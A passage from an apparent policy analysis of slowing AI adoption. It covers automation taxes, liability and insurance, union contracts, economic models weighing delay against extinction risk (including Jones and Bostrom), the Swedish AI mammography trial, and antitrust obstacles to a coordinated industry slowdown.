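summed over groups of workers. W is a group's total wages and m is spending on the technology. χ/χ̄ is the social value of giving that group a dollar, relative to the average, and ε is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%. Suppose displaced workers earn twice what employers spend on the technology, a dollar is worth 20% more to them than average, and 1% more automation cuts their wages by 0.2%. They then add 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or eight percentage points, to the tax. Other workers also add something,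 because automation raises their wages and they need the money less.

The tax should fall over time because W shrinks as people leave the affected jobs. Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to American clerical, sales, factory and transport jobs from 1986 and estimate that only 2.7% of workers a year moved out of the automated ones. Another 2% a year retired and were replaced by new workers. At that combined rate, 63% of the original group would still be in those jobs after ten years and 39% after twenty.

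The best tax on automation starts at 7–16%, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks. In the most cautious scenario, it starts at 7% and falls to 2.5% by 2010. If workers can save, the best policy holds back automation completely for about five years so they can build up savings and look for other work. Without a tax, automation leaves displaced workers 1–3% worse off over their lifetimes and everyone else 8% better off. The tax improves the displaced workers' position by two to four percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by one or two.

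Several changes to the assumptions would weaken or reverse this result. If the government could pay displaced workers directly, it should do that and leave the technology untaxed. If workers changed jobs quickly, few would need protecting. If a tax made them delay retraining, the government should phase it out sooner and might later have to subsidise automation. The model covers only technology that replaces workers, so it gives no reason to tax a program that makes a nurse more productive.

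In Lehr and Restrepo's model, halving the speed at which the technology improves lowers average welfare by 0.42%, even with no tax in place. Slower invention makes all automation more expensive without raising any money, while a tax raises money and prevents only the least useful automation. This favours a tax on use over the research caps in SB 27 as a way to protect workers' incomes. But the model leaves out accidents and the struggle over who controls the technology, which are the main reasons people give for those caps.

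### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that a government may have a reason to slow automation even if it does not care about inequality. In the paper's model, displaced workers may go through unemployment or retraining, lose 18% of their productivity when they change occupation, and cannot borrow against future earnings. Automation cuts their pay early, while its benefits to output grow over time. Employers weigh early costs against later gains at the market interest rate, but workers who cannot borrow value money now much more highly than that rate implies. Employers ignore this difference and automate too fast.

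The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to roughly 7% over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. The six-year delay is slightly longer than the AI Act's original timetable from proposal to application.

Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80% in welfare, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated the overall gain at 4% in their earlier working paper, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

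They also calculate what it would cost to help displaced workers equally with wage supplements instead. The average worker in an automated occupation would need $19,116 in present value. In 1980, about 60 million people, or 56% of the US workforce of 107 million, did routine work, so the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion. Taxing the other 47 million workers $4,615 each would raise about $217 billion. By the paper's figures, that leaves a gap of roughly $923 billion, or 33 times the present value of the US programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. A tax on automation may therefore be a realistic substitute for compensation that no legislature would fund.

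The argument fails if displaced workers can borrow, find equally good jobs quickly or get enough help from the state. Slowing adoption does not always require a new tax, because many governments subsidise investment in machines and could temporarily lower the subsidy, as South Korea did when it cut tax credits for automation.

It is uncertain whether either model applies to AI, because both describe automation that spread over decades and assume that displaced workers have other jobs to go to. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from a tax when wages diverged faster than they did in the past, which suggests that rapid AI adoption would strengthen the case for a tax. But if AI could do nearly all white-collar work, many people would have no better jobs to move to, and a tax meant to last until they had moved would have no natural end.

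### How much time a tax buys

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, an employer adopts a technology once its cost, including tax, falls below a worker's wage. If that cost falls at a steady rate g, a tax of τ delays adoption by ln(1 + τ)/g years. The cost of automation technology in the model fell by an average of about 1.4% a year between 1986 and 2007. The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen much faster, often by more than half in a year.

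| Tax on the technology | Delay if costs fall 1.4% a year | Delay if costs halve every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 years | 10 days |
| 7% | 4.7 years | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 6.7 years | 7 weeks |

These figures leave out the cost of reorganising a workplace, which falls more slowly than the price of AI. Still, a tax that would have given legislators several years in the 1990s might now give them less time than a public consultation takes.

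A fixed charge for each automated job would slow adoption more, because it stays the same when AI gets cheaper. If an employer had to pay half of a worker's wage every year after replacing her, replacing her would save money only once AI cost less than the other half. If AI costs halved every year, the charge would delay that point by a year. Such a charge would be far higher than either economic model recommends.

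### Proposals to tax AI

US tax law currently encourages automation. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and five large technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Four of the paper's 34 options would fall on employers who automate: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal tax treatment of labour and capital. Bill Gates has complained that the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*).

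Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text or other data that AI models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. These rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The revenue would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care.

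In an article for The American Prospect, Casar argued that the tax should slow job losses as well as fund new jobs. At its starting rate, it would probably do little to slow them. The automatic increase is more promising, since Congress would not have to vote again during a crisis. But the increase would come only after people had lost their jobs, and by then many employers would have dismantled the old way of working.

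Economists have also proposed basing the tax on the harm that automation does to other businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a market in which workers replaced by automation have less to spend, and the lost sales are spread across all firms. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss it causes, so the best tax in the model charges it for the other nine-tenths. To collect the tax, officials would have to know how many tasks each firm had automated, though records of AI purchases may help.

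Governments could instead make people cheaper to employ. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that lower taxes on labour would raise employment much more than the uniform cuts to capital taxes that the United States made between 2000 and 2018. They also support an extra tax on automation in some cases, because the last few tasks that employers automate save little money but still displace workers. But cutting labour taxes reduces revenue just when governments may need to support more people out of work.

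### Liability for harm

Liability makes AI more expensive in proportion to the harm it is likely to do. A fault-based rule makes a company pay for harm its AI causes only if the company was careless, while strict liability makes it pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Suppose a hospital could save $1 million a year with an AI system that decides which patients doctors see first. Proper checks would cost $100,000, and even then the system's mistakes would do an expected $1.2 million of harm to patients. Under a fault-based rule, a hospital that does the checks doesn't pay for that harm, so it gains $900,000 and adopts the system. Under strict liability it would pay for the harm too and lose $300,000 a year, so it waits for a safer system. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that fault-based liability mainly makes companies more careful, while strict liability also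 makes them use a dangerous product less.

Fault-based liability can delay adoption while nobody knows what precautions a court will expect. Strict liability can also delay adoption too much. A hospital that must compensate patients harmed by an AI system, but earns nothing when the system saves other patients' lives, might reject a system that does more good than harm.

Neither rule works well when victims cannot prove what happened or when the company cannot afford to pay. A small start-up may risk a billion-dollar disaster because it can lose no more than it owns. Many rights violations also cause losses that are too small to sue over or that the victim never discovers.

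The EU extended its strict liability for defective products to software, under new rules that cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims still have to show that a product was defective, although courts can presume this in some cases. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws also included a duty of care for AI companies, Stan reported. A duty of care is a fault-based standard, so a company that met it could release a model without paying for any harm the model still caused.

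The draft SAFE AI Act would require developers to have safety frameworks and file incident reports, and would impose civil penalties on those that break its rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such penalties usually go to the government rather than to victims. The reports could still help victims in court, since a developer that ignored its own safety framework would struggle to argue that it had been careful. The draft also leaves room for stronger state laws, so a state could add strict liability.

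### Insurers

Liability slows a company most when the company cannot insure against it. Insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming in the same year, and they worry that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had already asked state regulators for permission to use their own AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

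Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 some Lloyd's of London underwriters began covering losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform worse than expected, through Armilla, a company that first assesses the model. An insurer that demands such tests can slow adoption much as a regulator would, and can charge careless customers more. But it has an interest only in harms that lead to claims, which excludes constant surveillance of employees where that is legal.

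### What unions have won

Unions can slow adoption through contracts, without waiting for legislation. The Writers Guild of America won some of the best-known terms on AI after a 148-day strike against Hollywood studios in 2023. Under the contract, AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated text. It cannot require them to use AI, but they may choose to if the studio agrees.

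The contract did not stop studios from using AI for other work, and it left open whether they could train models on writers' scripts. It also could not protect writers from a fall in demand. Television writing jobs fell by about 42% in the 2023–24 season, as studios made fewer programmes and the strike stopped work for months. The contract expired on 1 May 2026, after less than three years, so the guild had to bargain over AI again.

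Video-game performers won more control over digital replicas of themselves in July 2025, after a strike of almost a year. Game companies covered by the contract need a performer's consent to make a replica and must disclose how they will use it. Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without this right, companies could weaken a strike by using replicas of the strikers.

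Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts delayed automation more directly. The International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024 and approved a new contract in February 2025. The contract raises pay by about 62% over six years and, until it expires in September 2030, bars equipment that works without any human involvement. Port operators may install partly automated equipment, but must first agree with the union on staffing. The ban gives legislators until 2030 to write rules for automated ports, but does not require them to do so.

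Some agreements mainly require employers to warn workers about new technology. In 2023 the Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas, won a right to notice of technology that would affect jobs, and $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates someone's job. The journalists' contract at the news organisation Politico requires 60 days' notice of AI that would substantially change their work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of two AI products had broken the contract. The right to notice proved enforceable, but it did not stop one of the products from launching more than a year before the ruling.

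A union can also accept automation in return for a share of the savings. In 1960 dockworkers on the Pacific coast gave employers much more freedom to use machines. In return, the employers promised not to lay off regular workers because of mechanisation, and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The deal protected existing workers' incomes well, but dock jobs declined over the following decades, so later generations had fewer chances to benefit.

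These contracts gave workers rights to consent, notice or money that they could enforce without a new law. But each covers one occupation or employer, and the workers had bargaining power because a strike would quickly stop work at a port or on a film. A call-centre worker whose employer can already replace her with AI has much less bargaining power.

### Where friction fails

Adoption can move to firms that a tax or contract does not cover. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most employers can automate without negotiating with one. A studio bound by the writers' contract competes with non-union producers and people who make videos at home. Companies can also send work to a country that does not tax AI, though this is easier for bookkeeping than for work tied to a place, such as unloading a ship.

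Open-weight models create another gap, because a business can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. Casar's bill would therefore tax a business that uses such a model to cut workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Officials would then have to work out why a company employed fewer people. The company could say that sales were down, or not replace staff who left.

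Large companies can absorb costs that stop smaller ones. A large bank can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and insurance over millions of customers, while a local lender with the same duties may give up on AI or go out of business. Measures that slow adoption overall could therefore still concentrate it among fewer companies, which is the opposite of what many of their supporters want. Charges proportional to use and exemptions for small firms partly avoid this problem, but exemptions also give large firms a reason to route work through small contractors.

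Temporary protection can also become permanent, because people who benefit from a tax or a ban on machines have a strong reason to fight for its renewal. In 1960, shipping companies began paying East Coast dockworkers a royalty on containers to make up for the work that containers eliminated. They still pay it, long after the original dockworkers retired. Such payments can be a fair way to share gains, but Lehr and Restrepo's case for a tax depends on ending it once most displaced workers have moved to other work.

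When Colombia opened to trade in 1990, its government had planned to lower tariffs gradually, but it cut them within two years, partly because it feared that a later change in politics would stop a slow reform halfway. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a gradual reform, with a quarter of the original protection still in place after ten years, would have been better for Colombians, assuming the government kept to the schedule. A legislature taxing AI could make keeping to its schedule more likely by writing the yearly tax reductions into the original law, so that supporters of a longer delay would have to win a new vote.

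## How long a delay is worth

A temporary tax or pause needs an end date, and choosing one means comparing what people lose by waiting with what they gain. Patients get new treatments later, and some die in the meantime. Workers and companies earn less. Some safety gains also come later, since better AI could help counter dangers such as new biological weapons. In return, society may lower the risk of irreversible harm, and legislators may write better rules on power and rights.

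### A break-even rule

Suppose that each month of delay forgoes benefits worth b, and that V is the size of the loss the delay might prevent. A delay of m months is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of that loss by more than

bm/V.

If b is 0.1% of V, a twelve-month delay must cut the probability by more than 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. A cut from 10% to 8% would be enough. If the probability were only 1% without the delay, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely.

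Here m is how many months late the benefits arrive, which may be far less than the length of the restriction. The cut in risk excludes any reduction from safety work that researchers would have done anyway. The same test applies to each extension, so a thirteenth month must cut the risk by a further 0.1 points.

Nobody has measured b or V for AI, or how fast waiting lowers the risk, so the rule is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. For example, two people who both put the risk at 10% will disagree about a pause if one thinks a year of research would halve that risk and the other thinks it would barely change it.

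### When the gain is a fairer rule

A law on automated hiring reduces an ongoing harm, and legislators who miss their first chance to pass it can often do so later. If the law is worth h a month and missing that chance would leave people without it for H months, a delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing the law in time by more than bm/(hH).

Suppose each month with the law in place is worth half the benefits lost in a month of delay. If early adoption would entrench the bad practice for twenty years, a twelve-month delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing the law by more than 10 percentage points. If legislators would pass the law two years later anyway, the same delay would at best break even, and only if it made earlier passage certain.

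Slowing only the harmful use can make the delay worthwhile again. If a halt on automated hiring does a tenth as much harm as a halt on all new AI, an increase of just over 10 points is enough for the two-year delay to be worthwhile. This favours narrow delays for most questions about rights, though not for deciding who controls the most capable models.

The sum also leaves out who loses and who gains from a delay. The patient who waits for a drug and the job applicant who gains a right of appeal are usually different people. Some would add that everyone is entitled to a fair hearing however much this harms others, in which case no value of h is right. Extra time can also make rules worse if companies use it to lobby.

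### Learning about harm before it is permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. Each industry in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, such as disinformation that harms democracy. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the harm will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming.

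An industry should switch once its gain from doing so exceeds

μλη × L.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would arrive, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and L is what society would lose if it could not. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and η is 50%. The chance that a disaster arrives in the first year and the industry cannot switch back is therefore about 0.5%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%.

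When harm is one to five times an industry's output, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology would do more harm. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short wait gives up little of the total. Even the least dangerous industries should wait about 18 years in the slower-growth example, by the paper's formula, partly because the new technology in that example starts out no better than the old one. That is no longer true of AI in many jobs.

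In the model, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the harm. A uniform tax delays them all but cannot change the order in which industries adopt, so a dangerous industry may still go first if outsiders suffer most of the damage. If regulators know which industries are most dangerous, they can do better by barring those industries from using AI until the risk has fallen.

The case for waiting weakens if people can reverse the harm. If every industry could switch back at once, each should adopt the technology as soon as it beats the old one. If the harm is smaller than what the technology produces, adoption should still be gradual, but faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. Faster adoption can also be best if rules prevent misuse.

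The most doubtful assumption is that people learn about harm at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. This may be true of AI's hacking skills, which laboratories can test, but it is less true of unfair hiring. Where people learn mainly from use, a trial in a few industries would be better than a complete halt. The economist Joshua Gans also finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand, though this argument is weaker when the harm is permanent.

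### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so the 1% risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they value extra spending less and staying alive more, so in the model they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

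How long people should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should not use AI at all in either case.

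Jones also models AI that poses a one-time risk at the outset. When γ is 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% even for infinite wealth. The limit rises to 29% if AI also halves death rates, because longer lives, unlike extra spending, do not lose value as people get richer.

Under Jones's assumptions, with γ at 2 and growth of 10%, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.7 points if AI would also halve death rates. Jones does not calculate these figures himself, but he notes that it may be best to delay while people can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to cover pauses, and corrected code published in 2025 shows that some pauses are worthwhile.

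### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to make extinction from AI a subject of serious study, argues for moving fairly quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. People alive today would then live longer on average if someone launched it now, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to average remaining life, the limit would be 33%.

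Waiting is worthwhile while safety research cuts the risk by more than enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 2.5%, and m₁ after it, about 0.07%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

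| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the chance that launching AI kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it drops by two percentage points in the first year. That is barely enough to justify waiting, so the best delay is only eight months. The chance that everyone dies would still be almost 19% at launch.

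The result depends heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which Bostrom chose to match an average remaining life of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that figure, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. This overstates the best delay, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but it would still be years rather than months.

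Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He advises reaching that point quickly, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This timing suits engineers better than legislators, because a company or government would already hold the system by then, and legislators would be trying to write rules for an organisation that might be more powerful than they are.

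### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks in return for a very long life. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

Bostrom says he chose to examine one ethical perspective and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The reader answered that caring less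 about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Bostrom's arithmetic also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Jones makes a similar assumption but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they should accept.

Even among people alive today, no launch date suits everyone. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor would gain more from an early launch, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. A delay is meant to give people time to settle questions about power, and who chooses the date is therefore one of them.

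### What a slowdown would have cost breast screening

A Swedish trial measured what AI can do for patients in breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists read each X-ray in the group without AI. In the AI group, software rated the risk, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk X-rays.

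Mammography screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, epocrates reports. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI, a 12% difference that was not statistically significant, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, reports that AI raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

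At those rates, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers a year with AI, or nearly 120 more for each month sooner it adopted the software. The trial did not measure how many lives this would save.

A slowdown of frontier AI would probably not have delayed any of this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial used Transpara, a specialised image-reading program. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had already tested a deep-learning system on earlier Swedish mammograms in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021). Enrolment in the trial began almost two years before the 2023 open letter, and PauseAI's proposed ban would exempt narrow tools like Transpara. A broad tax on AI or a slow approval process for medical software could have delayed this work.

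The evidence took longer to gather than most proposed pauses would last. More than three years passed between the end of enrolment and publication, because the researchers had to wait to see which women developed cancer between screenings. A newer model might not have helped much with those cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version of Transpara with a later one. The later version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to about the same share, roughly 45%, of those that appeared between screenings. The paper suggests that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine AI with radiologists.

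Future treatments may depend more on frontier models. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which would require far more capable models than Transpara. Someone who shares that belief should use a much larger b than someone who expects most medical progress to come from specialised tools and clinical trials.

### Time that nobody uses

Critics of a pause often doubt that the time would be used well. If there is only a 50% chance that legislators and researchers will use it well, the reduction in risk when they do must be twice as large to justify the delay, or 2.4 percentage points for the twelve-month delay in the first example. Past moratoria give some support to this worry, since rules seldom followed when the people who imposed a halt relied on others to write them.

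Bostrom adds that a pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. He also describes how decision-makers could say "not today" each time the launch date arrives, for the same reasons as before. A pause could then waste a great deal of time without anybody choosing a long one.

Governments can waste less of a delay by preparing before it begins. *Radical Optionality* argues that building the capacity to govern AI now makes sense for optimists and pessimists alike. An agency with trained staff and a draft law can use the first month of a pause, which a new agency may spend hiring. Officials can also base extensions on results. In Bostrom's model, launching sooner when safety tests go well and later when they go badly does better than any fixed delay.

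### Progress stored up during a pause

During a pause on training large models, companies could still buy chips and improve their methods. Bostrom warns that when such a pause ends, developers could put all of these gains to use at once, causing a sudden jump in capability that is more dangerous than steady progress. People would also have had less experience living with weaker models.

Suppose companies store 75% of the progress they would have made during a twelve-month pause. When the pause ends, AI quickly advances by nine months' worth of normal progress, leaving it only three months behind where it would have been. Legislators still get a year without a more capable model, but they must then deal with nine months of progress almost at once. During the year, they can pass laws that apply whatever the next model can do, such as a right to appeal against automated decisions. Laws that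 depend on knowing a model's particular dangers are harder to prepare.

Bostrom does not measure how much of the progress lost during a pause would be made up soon after it ended. Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only days suggests that nearly all of it could be. But that was a short delay to one training run, and less would probably be made up after a longer and broader pause. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training, and without new chips their research would slow too, if Tadepalli is right about how much research depends on chips.

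If a pause limited only research, companies could still build up a large stock of chips, because they can earn money by using them to serve customers. Governments could prevent this by also limiting new data centres, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps when the pause ends. The problem gets worse the longer chips and methods improve without such limits. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, by which time no government could control those models.

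## What makes a slowdown hold within one country

A slowdown lasts only while the companies it covers comply, and each could gain by breaking it. Whether they comply depends on what their rivals are doing, what the law allows and how far behind foreign developers are.

### Why no company wants to slow alone

A company that stops improving its models while its rivals carry on can lose customers quickly, because many customers can easily switch to a better model. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may leave, and so may investors. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

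Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, and each scores the results by its own profits and safety. The table shows one company's score.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 6 | 1 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

Each company scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 4 points, although both would get 6 if they slowed down together. A law that takes more than 3 points from any company that races makes slowing down the better choice. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 6 points. Whether SB 27's fines would deter racing therefore depends heavily on the percentage that the bill leaves blank.

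A rule that binds all rivals protects a careful company from losing customers to a less careful one, at least at home. The careful company's managers can also tell investors that the law requires them to slow deployment.

Voluntary promises do not change the scores, but they can still help. Anthropic's two-week wait and six-week training delay show that a leading company can take small steps alone. The AI Futures Project suggests that if all the companies trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down a little at a time, each continuing only while the others did. It calls this arrangement very fragile, since one defector could send everyone back to racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise, though this gives companies a reason to promise very little.

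### What competitors may not agree

Companies could try to solve the problem with a contract among themselves, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

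Two companies can probably warn each other about a new jailbreak without breaking antitrust law. Agreeing not to train a better model until June is riskier, because customers would get a worse product than competition would have given them.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies to slow deployment from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a trade group could not defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. In 1969 the government had sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. That case shows why antitrust lawyers distrust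 agreements to slow a technology, since the carmakers had allegedly delayed devices that would have protected the public.

Each company may still decide on its own to slow down. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, and the Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961. A company that obeys such a law has not made an agreement with anyone.

### The request for a waiver

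In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, partly supports Altman in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

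The administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but by October the administration was dismissing the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond a waiver for conversations.

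Some people who favour strict rules for technology companies also opposed the exemption. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to set the pace of research together could choose one that suits the leaders and keeps newcomers behind.

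On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down when, on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. They also argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

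The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, since rivals often do the same thing independently. Four executives can publicly share an opinion without committing to anything. The case is less than three months old and appears to be at an early stage, as is usual for antitrust class actions of that age. Even a weak suit can discourage talks, because successful plaintiffs can collect triple their losses.

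In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. A third thought the government should regulate developers directly instead, because they had shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

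The Justice Department and the FTC are already rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue over a plan. But the letter does not stop customers from suing, so it would not have protected the companies from the September lawsuit.

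### What a president could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against private antitrust suits. If the president finds a threat to national defence, companies can make voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. The provision's usual purpose is to increase supplies, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to slow down. This administration also seems unlikely to approve one.

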